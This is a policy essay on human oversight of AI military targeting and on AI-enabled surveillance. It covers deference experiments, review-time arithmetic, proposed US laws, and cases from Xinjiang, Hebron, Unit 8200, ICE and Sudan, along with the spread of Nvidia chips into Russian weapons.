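Researchers can test how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received an opinion described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. The opinion was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

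When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in the subject changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and some changes were improvements because some of the advice was right. Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

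In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed the machine's wrong advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

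Those percentages understate the problem, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the machine was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education explains the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

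The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5% versus 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if it really was well tested, but doing so would not have protected anyone using the experimental Air Force program that was "confidently wrong".

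*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference in a harder task. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked, and participants had to remember which of the two it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

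| | University sample, in person | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people online changed their answers in 65% of disagreements even when the advice came from a plain machine that communicated only by text. People who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had identified enemies, which suggests that participants took the task seriously. Random agreement raised participants' confidence in their own answers by about 16 points out of 100, although it carried no information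 about whether they were right.

The cadets' rate is not directly comparable, because some of them had made the same mistake as the machine and had no right answer to give up. If people were as accurate in those rounds as during practice, cadets abandoned a right answer about 11% of the time when the machine contradicted it, and civilians about 35%. Both rates are well below those Holbrook and colleagues found. One likely reason is that people could still check the aircraft against a guide, whereas the marks on the aerial images had disappeared.

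The evidence on serving officers covers their stated attitudes more than their behavior. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about how far they would trust AI in a series of hypothetical wars. The survey described systems with three levels of precision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. These attitudes are reasonable, but they don't show how the same officers would treat an AI's recommendation on a night shift after already reviewing dozens of others.

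In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, many participants doubted a robot's moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people rarely say that they follow advice blindly, and someone who doubts a robot's moral advice may still trust it to recognise a lorry.

### From the laboratory to the targeting cell

In laboratory tasks, researchers know the right answer and assign the advice at random, so they can be confident that the advice changed people's minds. These tasks cannot show how often this happens in war, where some differences from the laboratory could make it more common and others less common.

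Officers have far more training than online volunteers, and they can consult colleagues, lawyers and other intelligence. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real targeting. But participants in all three experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a target file often sees the recommendation first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The experiments also tested only whether people accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure omissions, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some staff apparently made that kind of mistake before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag outdated information.

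Advice was also wrong far more often in the experiments than it should be in a working system. But more accurate advice doesn't necessarily make officers safer. A review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Better software could therefore make approval less meaningful while still making strikes safer. Suppose a system misidentifies 10% of its targets and officers catch half of the mistakes, so 5% of its targets are wrongly approved. A better version misidentifies only 2%, but officers have learned to trust it and catch only one mistake in ten, so 1.8% are wrongly approved. Someone who cares only about wrongful deaths should prefer the second system, but Asaro would object that the officers using it have almost stopped deciding.

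### Seventy-two seconds

If 20 reviewers share 1,000 recommendations an hour equally, each handles 50, with 72 seconds for each. The two figures come from different settings. Vice Admiral Whitworth gave the figure of 1,000 for Maven's hourly targeting decisions. The 20 is the size of the team that used Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a figure Kahn and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. Neither figure is evidence that 20 people have ever checked 1,000 recommendations in an hour, so the 72 seconds only illustrates the scale of the problem.

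The figure of 20 seconds per target in Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such brief checks were probably wrong. Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the problem to the confidence level that commanders accepted. The table compares the review times.

| Time for each recommendation | Number that 20 reviewers can check in an hour | Reviewers needed for 1,000 an hour |
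|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3,600 | 6 |
| 72 seconds | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | 167 |

An average can mislead, because reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. Whitworth counted targets that officers dismissed as well as those they chose. If 20 reviewers rejected 900 weak recommendations in 20 seconds each, they would have nine minutes for each of the other 100. Hasty rejections may let an enemy escape, but they don't kill civilians. The time officers spend on the targets they approve is therefore much more informative than the average.

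How much time a person needs to review a target also depends on what they have to check. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in open desert is a tank, but it is not enough to find out that a building on an old military list has become a school.

### Remedies for weak oversight

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, and its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, mentioned concern about the erosion of meaningful human control. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. In June, ARI and other advocacy groups had asked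 Congress to require that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

Holbrook's experiments suggest that more time achieves little without more information. Participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked, yet most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed, because they learned nothing new by looking longer. Slowing decisions down helps if officers use the extra time to open the original report, request another photograph or call someone who knows the area.

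Slowing down also carries a military risk, since a rocket launcher may move or fire again. The risk is much smaller for a fixed building that has been on a target list for years. An army could require a long review for buildings and a shorter one for vehicles that are firing, which would have suited the Minab case.

Independent evidence is the main remedy in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026). Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it on 17 July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For five years, commanders or operators using AI-enabled systems would have to verify each target with a second source not generated solely by AI. The bill exempts missile defence, where there is no time for such a check. It would also require the Pentagon to report how much the new procedures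 had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would provide evidence on the drawbacks of slowing down.

The bill's test for a second source is weaker than it looks. An officer could have complied by "verifying" the Minab school against the outdated target database, which people had largely filled in by hand. A second source helps only if it could be right when the first is wrong. If software is wrong about 10% of targets and a separate check misses one mistake in five, errors on 2% of targets get through. If both rely on the same old entry, nearly all of the errors may get through, however many people look at it. A stronger rule would require recent evidence that the software did not use.

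The bill also accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal decisions. Because of the word "or", an army might comply by having someone watch a weapon that selects its own targets.

To make officers think before they agree with a machine, Holbrook and colleagues point to methods such as requiring a period of deliberation before its advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. The evidence they cite for these methods comes from an experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own results are a reason for caution, because their participants chose before hearing from the robot and still changed most of their answers when it disagreed.

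A stronger form of forced disagreement would assign a second officer, with access to different intelligence, to argue against each target. That officer would need protection from superiors who want a longer target list. If every objection fails, the role will soon become a formality, and a second signature may only make the first officer less careful.

Audits can show whether any of these measures work, but only if armies keep the right records. Centcom could not say whether AI had helped choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Auditors need to know what the software recommended and what evidence the officer opened. They should also examine a random sample of approvals, because complaints reach them mainly from places where somebody survived and could identify the attacker. If they found all 300 approvals in a random sample well supported, they could be 95% confident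 that fewer than about 1% of all approvals were unsupported.

An audit of past strikes comes too late for the people they killed. Armies could find out sooner whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding deliberately wrong targets to the queue awaiting approval, as airport managers test baggage screeners with images of weapons. Software would have to keep these false targets from reaching a weapon, even if a reviewer approved them.

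### Measuring control

In the most useful experiment, serving officers would review realistic target files, some of them wrong, during an ordinary shift. Researchers would randomly assign 20 seconds, 72 seconds or ten minutes to each file, and give half the officers evidence the software had not used. Another group would judge the same files without the software's recommendation. Comparing the groups would show how much the recommendation changes decisions, and how far extra time and evidence restore independent judgement. About 200 wrong files in each group would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%, provided many different officers took part.

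Researchers should count the valid targets that officers reject as well as the invalid ones they approve. An officer who rejected every target would catch every mistake, but no army would keep that procedure because it would also block every valid strike.

Records from real operations would show whether the laboratory results hold in war. The approval rate alone reveals little, because officers might approve 98% of recommendations if the software were excellent or if nobody were checking them. To work out how many of the software's mistakes the officers had caught, auditors would have to judge a sample of approved and rejected targets without seeing its score.

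Human approval can amount to control if trained officers catch nearly all of a targeting system's mistakes when given ten minutes and fresh evidence. In that case, an army that gives them only 20 seconds has chosen to do without that control. But if officers given the same time and evidence still approve many targets that similar officers reject when they see no recommendation, the recommendation itself is weakening their judgement. The danger would then arise from normal use of the technology, as its critics say.

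## Can AI surveillance be kept to lawful uses?

An officer who approves a strike usually relies on information from a surveillance platform, and police and immigration officers use similar platforms to decide whom to stop or arrest. People who blame misuse for the danger say that courts, warrants and contracts can limit these platforms to genuine suspects. Their critics reply that AI has made it cheap to watch everybody, and that governments can now do so without breaking laws written when mass surveillance would have required huge numbers of clerks.

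### From scattered records to an alert

A surveillance platform collects camera footage, phone locations, bank payments and other records, and its software links those that seem to belong to one person. It may correctly link a bank file and a police file that contain the same phone number. But it may also merge the files of two cousins who share a phone, and whatever either of them does will then count against both.

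Recognition software adds pictures and recordings to a person's file. Face recognition converts a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others. At a passport gate, it compares a traveller with one photograph. To identify a stranger in the street, it has to search a whole database, which creates many more chances for error. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search through a million faces will produce about ten wrong matches. Voice recognition works in much the same way, and transcription software lets analysts search calls for a word or a name.

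Some platforms also score people, either by adding points for behaviour that the designers consider suspicious or by using a model trained on past cases. When a score passes a threshold, the platform raises an alert. People choose the threshold and the list of suspicious behaviour, so an alert can reflect prejudice even when there is no technical error.

Suppose a platform reports with 85% confidence that a man sleeps at a particular flat. A detective could use the address to question him about a burglary, an immigration officer to arrest him, and an army to bomb the building. If the address is out of date, the detective can apologise and leave, the immigration officer may detain the wrong person, and the army kills whoever lives there now. The 85% applies only to where the man sleeps, not to whether he has done anything wrong.

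### The police app in Xinjiang

Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered a phone app that officials in Xinjiang, in western China, used to connect to a policing program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. At the time, the government was subjecting the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims to a campaign against what it called violent terrorism. The platform's data sources include face-recognition cameras, "wifi sniffers" that pick up signals from nearby devices, police checkpoints, bank records and visits to people's homes, according to SecurityWeek.

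Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains that a police surveillance platform in Xinjiang flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using more electricity than normal or carrying somebody else's phone, and prompted officials to investigate them. Experts cited by the UN estimated at the time that as many as a million Uighurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities were in internment camps. The police app examined in the report is evidence of how the platform worked by early 2019, but the platform may work differently now.

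This case is hard to describe as misuse by individual officials, because those who followed up every alert were doing what the government wanted. People who think the danger lies in how the technology is used can still argue that the policy was at fault, and that a better government could use the same software to find missing children. But their usual remedies, training and the chain of command, would have offered little protection, because training would have made officials more diligent in carrying out the policy and the orders came from the chain of command itself.

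### Checkpoints and phone calls in the Palestinian territories

Palestinians in part of Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank, have to pass two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras at Checkpoint 56 to reach most shops, jobs, schools and doctors. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) reports that witnesses first encountered Red Wolf, a face-recognition system, there in 2022. According to Jordan News, Red Wolf shows soldiers a green, yellow or red signal to guide them in letting a person pass, stopping them for questioning or arresting them. When the system fails to identify someone, soldiers add that person to the database.

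Soldiers also photograph Palestinians' faces away from the checkpoints. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, told Amnesty that commanders had instructed soldiers since 2020 to register as many Palestinians as possible with a phone app called Blue Wolf, which ranks units by the number of pictures they take. In East Jerusalem, police can use a camera network called Mabat 2000 to identify protesters.

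Red Wolf's databases contain only Palestinians, who are the only racial group among the area's residents required to use these checkpoints. About 850 Israeli settlers also live in the city. Better recognition software would reduce mistaken stops by soldiers, but it would also enforce the unequal rules more efficiently.

Amnesty based its findings on field visits, interviews and soldiers' testimony. It had no access to the software, so it could not measure how often Red Wolf makes mistakes. Its researchers avoided speaking to Israeli officials because they feared leaks, and Israel had not answered a letter when the report came out. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the army later said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". Amnesty accepts that some of Israel's policies may have had legitimate security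 aims but considers them grossly disproportionate.

Amnesty goes further and calls all face recognition that searches a database for a match incompatible with human rights law. Hebron is weak evidence for such a broad ban, because much of the harm there comes from who has to cross the checkpoint and what soldiers may do to them. Police would use the same method to search a railway station's cameras for a kidnapped child.

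Israel's surveillance of phone calls covers many more people. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with the website Local Call and *The Guardian*, covered Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the American National Security Agency. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

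In 2015 Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings, and many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer, concluded that traditional methods could not predict such attacks. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel became head of Unit 8200 in 2021 and won Microsoft's support for a separate area on Azure, its cloud platform. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people.

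Three intelligence sources said the unit had used these calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and that the calls often led to arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the store of calls "is where they find the excuse". The unit also rates how dangerous Palestinians' text messages are, much as Lavender rates people in Gaza. The army says it operates in accordance with international law. It also denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's own findings a month later seem to contradict this.

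### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called ELITE, built for it by Palantir. The app maps possible deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person and a confidence score for their current address. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which relies on internal documents and an ICE official's sworn testimony, reports that ICE uses the app to find places where many possible targets might live. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which includes the Medicaid health insurance programme, as the digital-rights group EFF points out.

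Even poor address data can help agents choose where to raid. Suppose ten people each have a 50% chance of still living at their listed addresses in one apartment block. Agents who go there will almost certainly find at least one of them, but on average five of the ten apartments will now be home to someone else.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, describes the app much more modestly. According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of AI systems, the AI only extracts addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants, and officers check the results before they act. DHS had presumed that ELITE was "high-impact" but decided for these reasons that it wasn't. The app's user guide, which the ACLU quotes, describes "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets through advanced analytics".

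Both descriptions may be accurate, because the inventory covers the language model that reads the documents, while the user guide covers the whole app. But if officials assess only the part that reads addresses, they may never assess the map that helps decide which neighbourhood agents will raid.

DHS does classify another app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact. Officers use it in the street to photograph faces or fingerprints and get possible matches from government databases. ICE began using it in May 2025, but *Mobile Fortify*, DHS's inventory entry for that year, lists the impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as still "in progress". Officers were therefore using the app to stop people while anyone it misidentified had no established way to appeal.

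### The case for courts and warrants

People who blame misuse can point to courts that have restrained immigration agents. On 4 February 2026, Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge in Oregon, ordered agents there to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk*). In his detailed opinion, he found a pattern of agents arresting people without making the individual judgement about escape that the law requires (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*).

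The order applies to an arrest whether the lead came from an app or a neighbour. An advantage of regulating what officers do is that the rule doesn't become outdated when they buy new software. However, the order came only after the arrests, covers one state, and doesn't stop agents from collecting addresses and faces.

A ban would also give up the benefits of surveillance. Several of +972 Magazine's sources said the store of calls had "saved Israeli lives" by preventing attacks, and one officer gave the example of a caller who said he wanted to become a martyr. Microsoft says it gave Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others. The FBI director says commercially available data has produced "valuable intelligence".

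These claims are plausible, but none is supported by a count of attacks prevented or hostages found, or by evidence that watching known suspects would have failed. Unit 8200 also failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of 7 October, in which about 1,200 people died. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, notes that critics blamed an overreliance on technology, including transcription programs that the unit used in place of fluent Arabic speakers. One failure doesn't prove the system never worked, but if attackers are rare, most alerts will be false for the same reason that most of a drone's flags are wrong in a town with few military vehicles.

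Hostage rescue is a better argument for targeted surveillance than for mass surveillance. Investigators who know whom they are looking for can ask a judge for the records of particular phones and delete the rest afterwards. Sariel, by contrast, wanted to find attackers nobody yet suspected, and a government that accepts this aim has a reason to record everyone.

### The falling cost of watching

Surveillance used to be expensive because it required many people. If it takes ten officers to follow one suspect around the clock, a force with 1,000 officers to spare can follow only 100 suspects and has to choose them carefully. No law sets that limit, but it protects everyone else from being watched. Critics argue that AI removes it, so a law that was adequate when police could watch 100 people may be dangerously weak once they can watch millions.

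By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Azure servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Listening to that much would take 100,000 people a year, at 2,000 working hours each. Outsiders can't tell how much of the data was calls, but listening to even a tenth of it would take 10,000 people a year. With transcripts, an analyst can search the calls for a name in minutes.

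American officials cite saved labour as a reason to use AI. DHS writes that ELITE handles records that officers find difficult and time-consuming to read. In *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, DHS describes the "time-consuming manual effort" of sorting tips from the public as the problem a language model should solve. Both are reasonable uses of software, but saving labour also lets an agency follow up leads it would once have ignored.

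Cheap storage also lets police collect evidence before they have a reason to search for it. A warrant normally requires them to give the reason first, but with a store of everyone's calls, they may find one years later. The West Bank officer's remark about finding an excuse for an arrest illustrates this risk, since almost anybody will have said something incriminating if the recordings go back far enough.

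AI surveillance can still require considerable labor and money. In Xinjiang, officials still had to visit homes and staff checkpoints, and in Hebron, soldiers had to photograph people one by one. Software mainly reduced the work of linking and searching what these people collected. One source told +972 Magazine that moving Unit 8200's data to Microsoft's cloud cost significantly more than buying servers would have. The unit had the budget to pay for the move, which gave it greater scale.

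### Data the government buys

Whether mass surveillance can be lawful, as the critics claim, depends on the country's laws. In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts long held that, under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they give to a company. If the doctrine applied to the location data that phone companies hold, the government could track almost anyone without a warrant.

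In *Carpenter* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that police carry out a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a theft from a Virginia credit union had obtained two hours of data from Google with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce location data for the phones in a given area at a given time. The Court ruled six to three that this was a search even over so short a period, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026, *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*).

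Both rulings suggest that the law can keep up with technology, but they concern data that the government compels a company to hand over. The government can also buy data. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertisers, and brokers collect and sell the information. On 18 March 2026 the FBI director, Kash Patel, told senators under oath that the bureau buys commercially available information, and said this was consistent with the Constitution and federal privacy law (FedScoop, 2026). His predecessor had told Congress otherwise in 2023 (The Washington Times, 2026). Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* notes that the Secret Service, the tax authority and the border agency have bought location data too.

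| How the government gets the information | Position under American law |
|---|---|
| It compels a phone company to provide days of location records | A search, which generally requires a warrant |
| It compels a company such as Google to provide two hours of location data | A search, since June 2026 |
| It buys location data from a broker | Unsettled, but agencies do it without a warrant |
| It combines records that its own agencies already hold | Outside both rulings |

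Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that most government bodies that had considered the question thought buying data was a valid way around the Constitution's limits. *End-Running Warrants*, a law journal article that predates the *Chatrie* ruling, concluded that such purchases broke no statute and that courts had not yet ruled on whether they were constitutional.

Supporters of the practice, including Senator Tom Cotton, argue that any business can buy the data, so it seems odd to forbid only the police from doing so. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, counters that police who want to search a home without a warrant cannot pay the landlord $100 for a spare key. Resch repeats this comparison in *Surveillance for Sale*.

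The comparison is good but not exact, because a tenant never agreed to let the landlord sell the key, whereas a phone user may have tapped "accept" on terms that let an app share locations. The Supreme Court left open how far that consent reaches, as ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out. Few people who tap "accept" to see a weather forecast expect the FBI to get their location data, so courts may well extend *Chatrie* to purchases, but agencies can keep buying the data until they do.

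The critics' claim is therefore partly right. American law does not clearly permit the government to track everyone, but it leaves agencies room to buy personal data, which they already do, and AI makes that data more useful. A detective could learn little from reading a billion phone locations line by line, but software can pick out every phone that spent a night at one address and a day at a protest. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes the purchases, called them especially dangerous because AI can comb through so much private information, TechSpot reported. Amodei gave a similar reason for keeping Claude out of mass domestic surveillance.

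Courts may also be slow to close the gap because few people can bring a case. The Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants because prosecutors had used the data against a defendant, who could then challenge it. If the FBI buys data on someone's movements but never mentions it in court, that person might never find out. Congress can act without waiting for a case, and Wyden has urged it to pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill.

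### Can a vendor enforce limits?

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it provided to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s reporting, including on the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Israeli newspapers reportedly described it as the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel.

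Microsoft's case is the best evidence that a contract can restrain surveillance. The company's standard terms prohibited this use, and it enforced them against Unit 8200 (Microsoft, 2025), a partnership that in 2023 it had expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A cloud provider can enforce its terms more easily than Anthropic could, because the customer's data sits on the provider's own servers.

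But Microsoft changed course only after journalists published what they had learned from leaked documents and intelligence officers. In May 2025, after an earlier review, the company had said it believed it was meeting its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and explained that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access, because the company promises not to look at what its customers store.

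Microsoft's two promises therefore conflict. It cannot reliably prevent customers from storing intercepted calls if it never looks at what they store. If it did look, hospitals and newspapers that use Azure would have to trust it with their secrets. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that neither the company nor its lawyers examined the military's content. Microsoft promises to make closer checks before it signs national security contracts and to give employees a new channel for reporting concerns anonymously. Those measures are useful because they don't require anyone to open a customer's files. One intelligence source said that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the audio files were.

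Microsoft's decision may have had little effect on the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had backed up the data beforehand and had lost no operational capability. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but according to CBS News, *The Guardian*'s sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

Amazon might find it harder to refuse. It and Google supply the Israeli government under the Project Nimbus contract. According to The Intercept (2024), Google says the ministries using its cloud agree to follow its terms of service. But leaked Israeli documents, described in an article republished by The Wire, indicate that the contract forbids both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches those terms. Both claims could be true, since the ministries could have agreed to terms that the companies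 gave up the right to enforce.

Berger argues that companies such as Microsoft still matter as a check on governments, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and officials rarely resist measures that might prevent the next attack. But Berger also expects governments to avoid suppliers that might cut them off, and asks where a company's responsibility would end, since an intelligence unit can keep a list of suspects in Excel.

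Microsoft's experience suggests that a vendor can withdraw its service and make surveillance less convenient for a while, but cannot stop a customer that has money and other suppliers. A law that covered every supplier would be harder to avoid. Israel's Justice Ministry seems to have recognized this in 2022, when it warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands, where most of the data was later stored, was preparing a similar law. Such an order could apply to Amazon's servers as well as Microsoft's.

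## What happens when many states and armed groups adopt the technology?

When Microsoft withdrew its services, Unit 8200 could plan a move to another supplier. Governments and armed groups that want AI weapons can often switch suppliers too, which weakens the claim that careful users can keep the danger low. A careful army cannot control the drones of a neighbour or a militia, and it may become less cautious if a less careful rival gains an advantage.

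### From a hobby computer to a cruise missile

The Nvidia Jetson is a family of small computers for robots, cameras and drones. They run image-recognition software on the device itself, so a drone can keep using the software after jamming cuts its radio link. Nvidia says it sells one version, the Jetson Orin, to students, developers and start-ups, and that it did not design the product for military use. A German shop charges €685 for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*.

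Russian engineers have used Nvidia's Jetson computers in weapons for years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a Jetson that the Lancet-3 attack drone used to seek and track objects. The later V2U drone has a Jetson inside a Chinese minicomputer, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain*. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a Jetson in the S-71M, a cruise missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* lists four types of Russian weapon with Jetsons, including the Molniya and a modernised Shahed-136.

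Most of this information comes from Ukrainian intelligence. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* cautions that no other source has confirmed the V2U's classification as an AI weapon. A Jetson in the wreckage doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because the same computer can lock onto a target that a pilot has chosen.

Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, used customs data to trace at least $108 million in Nvidia products that reached Russia despite sanctions. More than 300 companies shipped them, from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Tom's Hardware's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* notes that most of the firms Yle investigated had made only one such shipment. The United States or the European Union later sanctioned nearly 80 of the companies, according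 to UNN's *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components*.

The total covers all kinds of Nvidia products, so it doesn't show how many drones Russia could equip. But 1% of it would buy more than a thousand Jetsons at the German price. The average company shipped about $360,000 worth, so stopping one company of that size would have reduced the trade by about a third of 1%.

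Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). Restricting the supply of these parts might therefore slow production or make it more expensive, even if some still got through.

### Why software spreads faster than missiles

Collecting the pictures and training the model for image-recognition software may take months, but after that each copy costs almost nothing, whereas every additional missile needs its own engine, warhead and guidance unit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts such software with nuclear weapons, which need large facilities. Inspectors can also measure radiation from a nuclear warhead, but they have no comparable way to find out what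 a piece of software will do.

Armed forces can also obtain an enemy's software from crashed weapons. Ukrainian specialists could read the code from the drones used in the Zaporizhzhia attacks because it was unencrypted. An army that sends thousands of such drones across a front line should expect the enemy to recover some of them.

To turn the software into a weapon, a group still needs aircraft, explosives and people who can make the parts work together. It also needs training pictures that suit its own war, since a model trained on Ukrainian fields may perform badly in a Sudanese town. Groups that don't retrain the model may use it anyway, and every drone that carries a copy will tend to make the same mistakes. If one pilot mistakes a water lorry for a rocket launcher, the next may notice the difference, but a thousand drones running the same model would probably all misidentify it.

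### Sudan's drone war

States have been acquiring such weapons for some time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) cite a survey that found at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. Armed groups have fewer suppliers and less money, but the war in Sudan shows how quickly an armed group can catch up.

Sudan's war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. An analyst quoted in *Drones are Making Sudan's War Even Deadlier for Civilians* (Khaled, 2026) says the RSF began to use drones widely only in 2025. The conflict monitor ACLED found that drone attacks increased by 81% that year and deaths from them by 600%, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people as before. *Sudan's war becomes drone-driven tech race with civilians caught in the crossfire* (The National, 2026) reports that drones killed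 more than 1,000 civilians in the first five months of 2026, about 80% of all civilian deaths recorded in the conflict.

Most of the evidence suggests that human pilots control these drones. The army's reported contract for six Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones included three ground control stations, from which crews fly the aircraft (Ayin's *While Washington Calls for an Arms Embargo, Sudan's Arms Market Increases*). Both sides also use much cheaper drones, and the army has modified commercial quadcopters for attacks. ACLED reported that Ukrainian, Spanish and Colombian operators had been embedded with RSF units since mid-2025, probably to support drone operations.

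KATC's *Sudan's drone war* describes how the RSF used its drones at El Fasher, a besieged city in Darfur. Nathaniel Raymond of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab said that large Chinese-made drones circled the city, blocking people's calls for help and collecting communications data to find where they were hiding. Small quadcopters carrying explosives then attacked people in shelters, mosques and community kitchens. One strike on a mosque killed 78 people.

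The evidence of AI is much weaker. Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, said that some drones have visual technology "capable of distinguishing targets". The group said this to suggest that attacks on civilian vehicles may have been deliberate. The description would also fit a good camera monitored by a pilot, so it doesn't show that any drone chose a target by itself.

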